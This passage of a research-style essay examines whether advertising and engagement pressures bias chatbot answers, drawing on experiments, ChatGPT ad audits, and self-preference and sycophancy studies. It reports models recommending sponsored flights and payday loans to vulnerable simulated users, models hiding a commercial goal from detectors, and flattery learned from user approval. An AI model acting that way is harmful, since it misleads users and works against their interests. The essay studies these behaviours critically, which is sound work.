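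The score is harder to interpret when the books had labels, because somebody who saw every label but thought the chatbot's advice was fair would score zero. Many people may have known that a book was sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's enthusiasm for it, so the 35.1 percent doesn't mean that two-thirds of people missed the labels.

Participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real interest in the sponsored books. The evidence is weak because most people in every group preferred the dollar, and the test could have missed a moderate difference.

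The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be chance, by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. The 5-point drop is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. It was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they must have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

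Tang, Sun and colleagues had already found in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) that people overlook ads inside answers. In their study, 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour to do tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some got a chatbot that worked relevant products into its answers, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Between 67 and 88 percent of these people, depending on the version, noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions."

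### Do labels help?

Labels help people recognise promotion but have not clearly stopped it from working. In the book experiment, the warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points. The rough 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help moderately or not at all. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled version a few weeks later than the unlabelled one, on a separate group of people.

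In the study by Tang and colleagues, about half of the people who saw labelled ads said they had not noticed the "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer, and hardly anyone clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. An explanation inside the conversation might therefore reach more people than a link beside it.

People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but they trusted the chatbot less when the ads were labelled. Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, so the differences are uncertain. If the differences are real, a platform that tests designs by asking users what they like would tend to drop the labels.

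*LLMAdBench* (2026) points to a similar problem with ad placement. People compared versions of the same answer with the same ad in different places, and they tended to prefer those where the ad was less visible. When the ad carried a disclosure, they preferred it nearer the end. A platform that followed these preferences could make its ads harder to notice without meaning to deceive anyone.

All these labels applied to promotion inside the answer. ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, where labelling is easier because it only has to mark off a separate block.

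### Were the models just following instructions?

Developers train language models to follow the system prompt, so these experiments may only show that the training worked. A booking website that asks its assistant to put sponsors first is acting like a shop that sells its best shelf space. A model that ignored such requests would also be less useful to businesses that have good reasons for making them.

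This is a strong objection to the flight results. Wu and colleagues reply that their prompts encouraged sponsored recommendations without requiring them, so a model could recommend the cheap flight without disobeying. But "try to guide customers" towards the sponsors is still an instruction, and a model that does so is at least partly following it.

The objection is much weaker for payday loans. The system prompt told the model to promote the lenders "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Some of the simulated users needed money for a relative's insulin, and others had just gambled away their savings. A very expensive loan would rarely be necessary for their benefit, so most models went beyond the instruction when they recommended the lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus, given the same instruction, almost never recommended them. The flight prompts also didn't tell the models to keep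 quiet about the sponsorship.

Instructions to protect the customer did not reliably help. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's best interests, many became fairer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. In the replication, a similar instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent.

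Users got worse advice even if the models were only following instructions, so that objection mainly affects who is responsible. If a chatbot will promote almost anything when told to, its users are protected mainly by the platform's decision not to tell it to. Newspaper readers had somewhat more protection, because an owner who wanted to favour an advertiser had to rely on journalists, who could refuse, resign or talk to a rival paper.

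The newest OpenAI model in these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, shows that developers can build in more resistance. But it was refusing to push a business customer's goals, and OpenAI's own instructions outrank a customer's. The result therefore doesn't show what the model would do if OpenAI itself asked it to favour a sponsor.

None of these experiments shows that a consumer service gives its chatbot such instructions. If a company did, its chatbot's replies might not reveal it. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to tell whether a sales push came from a company's goal or from the model's own preference. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the programs scored about 94 when the models pursued the goal openly, but only 53 to 61 when the system prompt told the models to hide it. Training the programs on examples of hidden goals raised their score to 84 on models they had not seen before.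 Such a program could help an auditor decide where to look, but it would not prove that any particular reply was paid for.

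## Do the answers people actually get favour advertisers or the platform?

Nobody has yet shown that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers, but there appears to be no published direct test. Researchers have collected thousands of ads, checked whether the advertisers also appear in the answers, and compared how different chatbots recommend products. The evidence that language models can favour the companies that made them is somewhat better, although most of it comes from artificial tasks.

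### Ads and the answers above them

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran the first detailed study of ads in a live chatbot, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026). They used 91 simulated accounts, representing people of different incomes and racial groups, to put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in more than 127,000 conversations. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads mostly promoted companies rather than particular products and were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text".

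The study independently supports OpenAI's description of where the ads go. But it did not test whether the answer above an ad favours the advertiser, which can happen even when the ad sits in its own box.

The simulated accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference cut the odds by almost two-thirds. For example, if an account had a 12 percent chance of seeing an ad, one from a neighbourhood where the median household income was $50,000 higher would have a chance of just under 5 percent. The study found no statistically significant difference by race, but its sample was too small to rule one out.

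Lurie and colleagues could not explain the income pattern. It looks like the reverse of what Herman and Chomsky described, since newspaper advertisers wanted affluent readers. But the study counted ads, not what advertisers paid for them, so richer users may still be worth more to OpenAI. It also doesn't show whether poorer users get worse answers.

Two companies that sell tracking tools and services to marketers have measured how often ChatGPT's answers mention or cite the companies whose ads appear with them. SE Ranking gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July, and 12,974 of the answers came with an ad. Those answers cited the advertiser's website as a source in 3.63 percent of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44 percent (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). They cited the exact page that the ad linked to only 12 times. Among the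 prompts that the marketing agency Seer tracks for clients, the advertiser appeared in the answer 5.4 percent of the time and among the sources 3.3 percent of the time (Seer Interactive, 2026, *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*).

These figures show that buying ads does not guarantee a company a place in the answer. Deda also tells companies not to expect advertising to improve their visibility in the answers, but the data cannot support that advice because they don't show how often the same companies would have appeared without buying ads. If the rate would have been 4.44 percent anyway, advertising made no difference to brand mentions, but if it would have been 2 percent, advertising more than doubled them.

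Poorly matched ads also keep the overlap low. About one in seven ads in SE Ranking's data was no more related to the question than an ad picked at random. Someone who asked for the best dating apps saw an ad for Quince, a clothing and jewellery retailer that a sensible answer would have no reason to mention. In Google's AI Mode, SE Ranking found the advertiser's website among the sources 11.53 percent of the time, about three times as often as in ChatGPT. That could mean that Google favours its advertisers, or equally that it is better at matching ads to questions.

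In SE Ranking's data, the grocery company Hungryroot supplied 80 percent of the ads on food and drink prompts, and Booking.com supplied 63 percent of those on travel. These are shares of ads rather than money, and a different set of prompts could change them a lot. But a company that dominates one subject might have influence there, even if OpenAI as a whole could easily do without its ads, so such subjects seem the first place to look for bias.

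### How chatbots recommend products

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful audit of live product recommendations, though it did not involve ads. In early September, the researchers asked each of five systems 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots, three times per question. Three systems were consumer services (ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews), and two were the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that software developers use. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 responses. Of the 836 responses from consumer services, 700 recommended at least one product or brand.

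| In answers that recommended something | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the first person ("my pick would be…") | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Some product called the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Products in common when the question was repeated | 18% | 29% | 42% |

ChatGPT's recommendations read much more like personal advice. That could make a biased recommendation more persuasive, but it isn't evidence of bias. Ad funding doesn't predict the style, either. Google sells ads around AI Overviews, which almost never used the first person, while the Gemini app had no ads and used it slightly more often. The audit also used ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI shows ads only to logged-in users.

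The last row of the table matters more for detecting bias. It compares two answers to the same question and shows what share of all the products they named appeared in both. If each answer named five products, ChatGPT's 18 percent would mean that the two had only one or two in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. A user who sees ChatGPT recommend one phone yesterday and a sponsor's phone today therefore learns almost nothing about whether sponsorship influenced the answer.

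Models also favour some brands over others for reasons that seem to have little to do with advertising. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that many large, established brands got no recommendations. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, the models tended to prefer premium brands such as DeWalt and Patagonia to mass-market ones such as Black+Decker and L.L.Bean. An auditor who compared DeWalt with Black+Decker could easily mistake this preference for the effect of an ad campaign.

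### Did the answers change before the ads arrived?

Seer Interactive says that OpenAI altered ChatGPT's recommendations to prepare for advertising. Its analysis, *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, covers 206,412 responses involving 43 brands, from mid-November 2025 to late January 2026. The average number of sources per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 at the start of December. The tracked brands appeared in 41.3 percent of responses in November, 46.2 percent in December, 43.7 percent in early January and 37.3 percent in the days just before OpenAI announced ads on 16 January.

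Something probably changed, since the number of sources nearly doubled and the sample is large. But Seer has no evidence that advertising was the reason. OpenAI launched a shopping research feature in late November and a new model, GPT-5.2, in December, and either could have changed which sources and brands appeared. Christmas shopping could also have had an effect, because websites publish many gift guides then.

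Seer Interactive also reports that a larger share of the questions were requests for advice or an evaluation, and treats this as a sign that OpenAI was prioritising commercial topics. But the people who set up a tracking tool usually choose its questions. A change in the mix of questions could have changed the brands' visibility even if ChatGPT had stayed the same.

Seer also emphasizes that 55.8 percent of brands (24 of 43) lost visibility, but 43 coin tosses will give at least 24 heads more than a quarter of the time. The average fall of 4.2 points was statistically significant, so chance may not explain it, but a significance test can't identify the cause.

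The bigger problem is that Seer's explanation would fit almost any result. Seer attributes increases in brands' visibility to testing by OpenAI, and decreases to OpenAI creating scarcity so that companies would have to pay. *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* (Halliday, 2026) links the launch of ads in February to a 41 percent fall in citations on questions about brands, though citations recovered by March. If both this fall and the rise in citations before the launch count as effects of advertising, it is hard to say what would count against the idea. Tracking the same questions on a chatbot without ads would have helped, because a change across the whole web should affect both chatbots.

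### A direct test

A better test would follow companies that start buying ads and compare them with similar companies that don't. The studies of newspapers and magazines used the same basic idea. Researchers would ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after the advertisers' first ads ran and record how often it recommended each company's product. They would need to use the app or website, with both free and paid accounts.

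The before-and-after comparison can't show by itself that advertising changed the answers, because companies often advertise when they are already getting attention. For example, a tent maker might buy ads for a new model in the same month that reviewers write about it, and ChatGPT might mention the tent more because of the reviews. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) found a similar problem when it measured whether a chatbot's mention of a brand leads people to visit the brand's website. Visits had risen in the three days before the mention. The apparent effect fell from 2.37 percentage points to about 0.5 after adjusting for that rise and for other brands in the same category.

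The comparison companies should therefore sell similar products at similar prices and have similar reviews. ChatGPT should also have been recommending them about as often as the future advertisers, with the two rates moving in parallel for several weeks beforehand. The effect of advertising is then the advertisers' change minus the other companies' change. Here is an example with invented numbers:

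| How often ChatGPT recommends the product | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan, advertisers | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Free plan, similar companies without ads | 30% | 33% | +3 points |
| Paid plan, advertisers | 30% | 33% | +3 points |
| Paid plan, similar companies without ads | 30% | 33% | +3 points |

On the free plan, the advertisers gained 6 points and similar companies gained 3 without buying ads, so the estimated effect of advertising is 3 points. On the paid plan, both groups gained 3 points, so the estimated effect is zero. This pattern would point to something OpenAI does only on the free plan.

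A 3-point effect on both plans would be harder to interpret. It could come from how their shared model was trained, or the advertisers could have had better publicity that the researchers missed.

A 3-point shift is small compared with how much ChatGPT's answers vary, so the test needs a lot of them. The estimate combines four percentages (advertisers and others, before and after), and each adds its own random error. For a base rate of 30 percent, the number of answers needed in each of the four groups is

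*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 7,300.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The test therefore needs about 29,000 answers on the free plan alone. Showing that the free plan's effect is 3 points larger than the paid plan's would take about 14,600 answers in each of eight groups, or 117,000 in total.

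The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they won't be. If *Wirecutter* drops a tent from its recommendations, every later answer about that tent may change at once. Suppose each group has 50 answers about each company, and answers about the same company have a correlation of 0.05 after allowing for its usual popularity. The number of answers needed then rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 25,000 per group, or 500 advertisers and 500 comparison companies. Asking about more companies therefore helps more than asking more questions about the same ones.

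There are enough advertisers for this. SE Ranking found 1,159 in its data and Seer found 3,697. *CHO-Bench* (2026) draws on public libraries of ads that people have seen in ChatGPT in the United States and India. Researchers could use such libraries to find new advertisers, but their start dates would be rough, since a company may buy ads for weeks before anybody adds one to a library.

Random assignment would solve most of these problems. Researchers could recruit several hundred small businesses that want to advertise, then draw lots to decide which start now and which wait two months. They wouldn't need OpenAI's help, because its advertising system is self-service. But OpenAI has little reason to favour a small shop, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence that it doesn't favour large advertisers such as Booking.com.

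Researchers could also turn ads off in a randomly chosen half of the free test accounts. If the accounts with ads got more recommendations of the advertisers' products, reviews or publicity would be unlikely to explain the difference, because both halves would be asking about the same companies on the same day. But if OpenAI favoured advertisers throughout the free plan, both halves would get the same biased answers and the test would miss the bias.

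None of these designs would detect a change that helped sellers in general. If OpenAI chose versions of ChatGPT that encouraged more shopping, companies that don't advertise would benefit too, and subtracting their gains from the advertisers' gains would hide the effect. Comparing ChatGPT with a chatbot that has no ads could reveal it. Researchers should also record whether an answer mentions a recall or a cheaper rival, not just whether it names a product. This would test the second prediction, that answers leave out facts harmful to advertisers.

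### Why tests through developer interfaces can mislead

If OpenAI favoured advertisers through instructions or search rankings that it used only on the free plan, researchers would miss this by testing an API, the interface that lets a developer's software use a model directly. An API has no ads and usually leaves out the platform's own system prompt. It would, however, make 29,000 answers much easier to collect, because researchers can choose the exact model, fix its settings and send thousands of questions overnight.

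Even without ads, the ChatGPT website and the API give different answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the website and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to the API. On average, the two answers shared 12 percent of the websites they cited, and in 61 percent of pairs they shared none. The API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while the website cited more technology magazines. Someone who tested only the API could therefore overestimate how much the website relies on companies' own marketing. The website and the API may also have used different models, since the website does not show logged-out users which model they are using.

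Web search is not the only reason that answers from chatbot interfaces differ from those from APIs. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both, with web search switched off where possible. The APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and their answers were slightly more consistent. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts, or changing the models' settings, did not reliably close the gap. A 3.4-point difference in accuracy isn't directly comparable to a difference in recommendations, but it is about as large as the shift that the test above is meant to detect.

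APIs can still provide data that the websites don't show. In the audit of shopping questions, the search behind OpenAI's API returned an average of 37 pages per question, but the final answer cited only three. An auditor could study which of those pages the model doesn't cite, then check whether the same pattern appears on the website.

### Do chatbots favour their makers?

*DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of self-preferencing. Its 660 prompts are designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including brand bias, or favouritism towards the developer's own products. A typical prompt might ask a model which chatbot is best. Kran and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and concluded that some were "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products.

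The answers can show favouritism, but not whether the company intended it. A model might praise its maker because its training data included many of the company's announcements, or because its instructions tell it who made it. *DarkBench* also used language models to judge the answers, including models from some of the companies under test.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the cause. In their chat interfaces, four popular models strongly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. This preference disappeared when the models were used through APIs, apparently because they often could not identify themselves. When the researchers told a model it was a rival model, it favoured the rival instead.

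So naming the chatbot in its system prompt may be enough to produce the bias, even if nobody at the company intends it. The bias also affected more practical tasks, such as evaluating job candidates and proposals for security software. None of the tasks was an ordinary shopping question, so it is unclear how often the bias leaves customers worse off.

The September audit contains some indirect evidence from live services. Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube, which Google owns, in 30 percent of the answers that had sources, while ChatGPT cited no single website in more than 14 percent of its answers. But AI Overviews cited Reddit, which Google doesn't own, even more often, and Google's Gemini app cited YouTube only 7 percent of the time. It would be odd for Google to deliberately steer people to YouTube in one product and hardly at all in the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also quote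 an AI Overview that named an Oppo as the best camera phone, even though Google makes its own phones, but that is only one answer.

Amazon has the clearest motive to favour its own products, and there is fairly strong evidence that its shop does so. Jeffries and Yin (2021), two journalists at The Markup, examined 3,492 popular searches and found that Amazon often ranked its own brands and exclusive products above competitors with better ratings and more reviews. If Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, uses the same rankings, it could favour these products too, even without instructions to do so.

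The evidence about Amazon's assistants is weaker. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash and colleagues (2022) studied the older voice assistant Alexa, which usually offers shoppers a single product, described as "a top result". For about 68 percent of 1,000 searches, Amazon's own website ranked at least one other product above Alexa's choice. For 30 of these searches, the researchers showed people Alexa's choice and the website's first result, and people preferred the website's result about 73 percent of the time. Alexa's choices may still have had an innocent explanation, such as faster delivery, and the finding doesn't show that they favoured Amazon's brands. A proper test of Rufus would ask it to choose between near-identical products, such as two packs of AA batteries with the same price and rating, only one of which is an Amazon brand.

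## Do advertisers' preferences about topics and mood shape conversations?

Advertisers' preferences help determine which ChatGPT conversations carry ads. No published evidence shows that they have changed what ChatGPT says in those conversations, although OpenAI has some financial reason to allow it. Keeping ads out of a conversation about a bereavement doesn't hurt the user, but making the conversation shorter or more cheerful could do real harm.

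### Where ads can appear

When the ad test began in February 2026, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. It said it would expand as its safeguards matured. The most relevant later changes from the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) are listed below.

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default |
| July | Clearer lists of the health and finance ads that OpenAI may accept, and in which countries |
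| August | Ads for legal services allowed in the United States |
| September | OpenAI may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | More detail on which conversations cannot carry ads |

The April change opened the most new topics to ads. For example, someone who asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works can now see an ad below the answer. OpenAI confirmed the change to Marketing Brew for *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. In August, Search Engine Journal noted in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI's February announcement still contained the old rule.

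OpenAI has separate rules about who may advertise. It approves health insurers, dentists, banks and lenders case by case, mostly in the United States, and bars ads for debt settlement and credit repair. An approved lender still can't advertise in a conversation that the placement rules exclude.

The November rules divide the excluded conversations into two groups. "Brand-unsafe contexts" include hate, weapons and graphic violence, but also political campaigning, contentious social issues, disasters and armed conflicts. "Sensitive user contexts" include serious illness, grief, loneliness, relationship distress, housing instability and serious financial hardship.

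The brand-unsafe list closely resembles Herman and Chomsky's account of what sponsors avoid. A person who asks about a war is not necessarily vulnerable, and OpenAI says these rules help advertisers avoid unsuitable placements. The sensitive list is harder to interpret. OpenAI rightly says an ad could feel intrusive there, but few advertisers would want a bereaved person to see their ad at that moment anyway, so it is unclear from the rule whose wishes came first.

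The sensitive list also covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. If the rule works, OpenAI earns nothing from ads in the conversations where a user's attachment is most worrying, but the same user may still see ads in conversations about other topics, such as luggage.

### What advertisers can exclude

Advertisers distinguish between brand safety and brand suitability. Brand safety concerns material that no mainstream company would want to fund, such as terrorist propaganda, according to *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026). Brand suitability concerns lawful but sensitive material, which one company may accept and another may avoid. An airline might avoid a report on a plane crash that would not bother a shoe shop.

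OpenAI applies the same rules to every advertiser, and companies soon wanted to set their own. At the end of August, Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* mentioned reports that OpenAI was working on "exclusion targeting", which would let advertisers name contexts to avoid. Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads quietly adds negative phrases* described a limited version, called Negative Phrases, that had already appeared in some advertisers' settings. OpenAI now offers it for "narrow placement requirements" set by a brand's own policies.

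Some of OpenAI's competitors give advertisers more control over where their ads appear. Thrad, a company that places ads in AI assistants, lets advertisers exclude whole subjects. Thrad's *Brand Safety for AI-Assistant Ads* suggests that a maker of consumer goods could avoid prompts about product recalls, and a software company could avoid prompts about regulatory investigations. Under the second prediction, answers would omit these facts. But when an advertiser avoids a conversation about its recall, the answer doesn't change, and the user may be better off without the ad.

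When one advertiser excludes a topic, OpenAI probably loses little revenue, since another advertiser can win the auction for the same space. It loses more if many advertisers avoid the same topic.

DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) are the two firms in OpenAI's brand suitability trials, which OpenAI announced on 5 October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The firms will evaluate placements in controlled tests and will not see real users' conversations, according to Scanlon's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT Ads more measurable* (2026). This protects privacy, but the results will depend heavily on how well the test conversations resemble real ones.

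IAS says a small group of advertisers already receives its reports, which use the company's existing categories of unsafe and unsuitable material. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, points out that IAS has not said how it collects the data. The trials assess whether a conversation suits an advertiser. Neither firm has announced an audit on behalf of users, which would have to test whether advertising had made the answer worse.

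### How often ads appear

The wording of a question seems to affect how often ads appear more than its subject does. Evertune collected about 2 million ChatGPT responses to 3,850 prompts in July and August. Ads appeared in an average of 72 percent of responses to prompts with shopping phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300", but in about 13 percent of responses to prompts about quality, such as which car is the most comfortable.

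Ad frequency also varied by subject. Prompts about pharmaceutical products drew less than half as many ads as those about cars, hotels or banking. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports ad rates from 6.7 percent for games to 17.8 percent for home and garden in an earlier set of about 401,000 prompts.

SE Ranking's July data include a comparison with Google's AI Mode. Deda reports the share of prompts on each subject that produced an ad:

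| Subject | ChatGPT | Google AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and hobbies | 34.9% | 59.6% |
| News and politics | 28.8% | 6.8% |
| Healthcare | 28.7% | 2.6% |
| Finance | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| Travel | 15.0% | 50.4% |
| Relationships | 12.8% | 29.8% |

The two columns differ more than they would if advertisers everywhere simply avoided the same troubling subjects. Deda suggests that Google is more careful about health because it has had over two decades to develop its advertising rules. Each company's mix of advertisers probably matters too.

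The healthcare figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules. Search Engine Journal notes that the prompts were commercial queries about healthcare, not descriptions of someone's illness. The news and politics figure is even less alarming, because many of those prompts asked about newspaper subscriptions and more than half of the ads had little to do with the question. One person looking for a subscription to a New Jersey newspaper, for example, saw an ad for a Texas electricity company.

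The choice of prompts can reverse the ranking of subjects by how often ads appear. OtterlyAI, which also studied ChatGPT in July, found ads in 85.9 percent of answers about finance and insurance, the highest rate of any industry, and in 42.3 percent of those about healthcare, the lowest. In SE Ranking's data, the rate for healthcare was almost twice the rate for finance. All these companies sell marketing tools or services, and none of the studies tested the private conversations that OpenAI's rules are meant to protect. Their figures show that buying language attracts ads but are weak evidence about which subjects advertisers avoid.

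### What happened to newspapers and YouTube

Online newspapers have dealt with similar exclusions for years. Rijo explains that advertising software checks a page's category and risk score before bidding. The auction takes milliseconds, so a checking firm has to score the page beforehand. Some software also lets advertisers refuse pages with no score, which could easily exclude a breaking news story that hasn't been scored yet.

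In early 2020 many advertisers blocked pages that contained the word "coronavirus". Newspapers therefore lost advertising on stories that huge numbers of people wanted to read, but they still covered the pandemic heavily. Readers would have noticed if they hadn't. Stories with smaller audiences are at greater risk, because an editor who drops an investigation into care homes, for example, may lose few readers and gain some advertising.

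Pressure from advertisers led YouTube to change its rules. In 2017 the *Times* of London found big companies' ads running beside extremist videos. More than 250 advertisers suspended their spending, by the newspaper's count. A senior Google executive apologised on 20 March, and the next day Google announced stricter content policies and gave advertisers more control over where their ads appeared.

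YouTube shares advertising revenue with its video creators, so losing ads cuts their income. Some creators began using euphemisms such as "unalive" for killing or suicide, and others relied more on sponsors or paying fans. These examples show that people will change how they discuss troubling subjects to keep ads, but they don't show how much of YouTube changed or how many subjects creators dropped.

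A YouTube creator can see which video lost money and make the next one differently. ChatGPT doesn't automatically adjust this way, because the model isn't paid for its answers. Those answers would shift toward advertisers' preferences only if OpenAI let advertising results shape the model, deliberately or by accident.

### From avoiding conversations to changing them

OpenAI could respond to these revenue differences by investing more in features for shoppers. There is good evidence that it is building commercial features. Besides testing Sponsored Agents, it has connected its advertising system to Shopify, whose software runs online shops. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a format that puts several companies in one sponsored space and gives advertisers more chances to reach people researching a purchase.

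But these features don't show that advertisers decide what ChatGPT is good at. Subscribers who never see ads also want help with shopping, and OpenAI has many other products. It would be better evidence if ChatGPT's answers about a topic like tenants' rights got worse while its shopping advice improved, with no technical reason for the difference. None of the research on ChatGPT's ads has made this comparison.

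ChatGPT could also encourage people to start shopping. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions about product quality, and about 130 of the answers carry ads, as in Evertune's data. It then adds a sentence to each answer offering to find the best price, and 100 people accept (an invented number). If 72 percent of the new answers carry ads, that adds 72 ads, an increase of 55 percent. A company might be tempted to add such offers for this reason.

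The evidence that advertisers' preferences have shaped conversations is very weak. The requests for advice that Seer Interactive counted rose by 31 percent in December 2025, but those were users' questions to ChatGPT. A test would have to count the offers and suggestions that ChatGPT makes.

A softer tone on troubling subjects would be the closest match to the buying-mood prediction, and OpenAI's ad placement rules could plausibly lead to one. OpenAI considers whether a sensitive subject is central to the conversation and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Suppose someone asks for a cheaper phone plan and mentions having just lost a job. If ChatGPT asks how they are coping and whether they can pay the rent, the conversation may become one about serious financial hardship, where ads can't appear. If it only compares phone plans, an ad can probably appear.

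If OpenAI chose between versions partly by advertising revenue, it could end up choosing the one that asked fewer difficult questions. But OpenAI has not said that it does this, and there appears to be no published test for such a change in tone. A person asking about phone plans may also simply want a brisk answer.

OpenAI has easier ways to sell more ads. Scanlon reports that advertisers complain of too little ad space for the money they want to spend, and OpenAI can add countries, formats and ad spaces without risking worse answers. According to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*, OpenAI's advertising executives say that ads must not harm the user's experience and that advertisers' returns come second. One would expect them to say this, but these priorities also make sense while advertising supplies so little of OpenAI's revenue.

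Pressure from advertisers could grow. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* advises advertisers to press OpenAI for tools that show why an ad appeared. If advertisers could see how well their ads did in each kind of conversation, they could more precisely reward or punish particular subjects, as *Río Negro*'s government advertiser did.

### A chatbot does not choose a front page

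It is much harder for advertisers to keep a whole subject out of ChatGPT than out of a newspaper, because editors choose what a newspaper covers, while users usually choose what to discuss with a chatbot. If a newspaper prints nothing about a dangerous heater, many of its readers will never know to ask about it. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether the heater is safe has already raised the subject and would easily notice if the reply ignored the question.

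Users have less control over what an answer includes. A person who asks how to heat a cold bedroom may not know that one kind of heater has caused fires. Whether the answer mentions the fires depends on ChatGPT, and a short, pleasant answer could leave them out without refusing any part of the request.

Suggested follow-up questions weaken the user's control further by introducing new subjects. After an answer about poor sleep, a chatbot could offer to compare mattresses or to explain the signs of sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Either offer would be reasonable, but if the chatbot offered most people the mattress comparison and rarely mentioned the disorder, it would influence which subjects people consider, much as an editor does. Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly dropped, show that a company can sell this kind of influence.

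Users can ignore a suggestion, so its influence depends on how often they follow it. Researchers could measure that influence by hiding suggestions from a random half of volunteers and comparing what the two groups ask next.

### Using the rule changes as a test

Researchers could use the April rule change to test whether advertising alters answers. The change made financial advice eligible for ads by default, but not political campaigning. Researchers with saved answers from before April could repeat the same questions on both subjects and record each answer's length, warnings, mentions of free help and offers to compare products. If advertising influences the answers, the finance answers should have changed in ways that the politics answers did not. Researchers would need several months of earlier answers, because OpenAI updates its models and an update could affect one subject more than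 the other.

Comparing countries would not require old answers. OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare ads outside the United States, so a researcher could ask about migraines from free accounts in the United States and New Zealand on the same day, and check whether the American answers offered more products or fewer warnings. Medicines and health services differ between the two countries, so the researcher should also ask the same questions from paid accounts in both, and subtract the difference between those answers. Like other comparisons between accounts, this one would not detect a bias in the model itself if all the accounts use the same model.

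## Does the pursuit of engagement make chatbots flatter and agree?

The pursuit of engagement probably makes chatbots flatter users more. People like agreement and come back for it, and companies consider both approval and return visits when they choose which version to release. But chatbots also flatter when they carry no ads, and even when no company is trying to keep their users, so funding can't be the whole cause. Funding seems more likely to affect how much flattery a company will tolerate.

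### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister and asks a chatbot who was right. The chatbot could take the user's side or point out that the user had broken a promise. Many people would prefer the first answer and give it a thumbs-up within seconds, long before they found out whether the advice had helped.

Preference training then makes answers like the first more common, to an extent that depends on how much weight the developer gives to users' approval. In a simple version, each answer's score is

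(1 − *w*)*A* + *wU*,

where *A* measures accuracy and helpfulness, *U* is the approval it gets from users, and *w* is the weight on approval. Say the frank answer has *A* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.5, and the flattering one has *A* = 0.7 and *U* = 0.8 (all invented numbers). The flattering answer wins whenever *w* is above 0.4. A developer who raises *w* from 0.35 to 0.45 has made a fairly small change, but training now favours flattery on every question of this kind.

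If people also like the new model and return to it more often in an A/B test, the company has a reason to release it.

### The GPT-4o update

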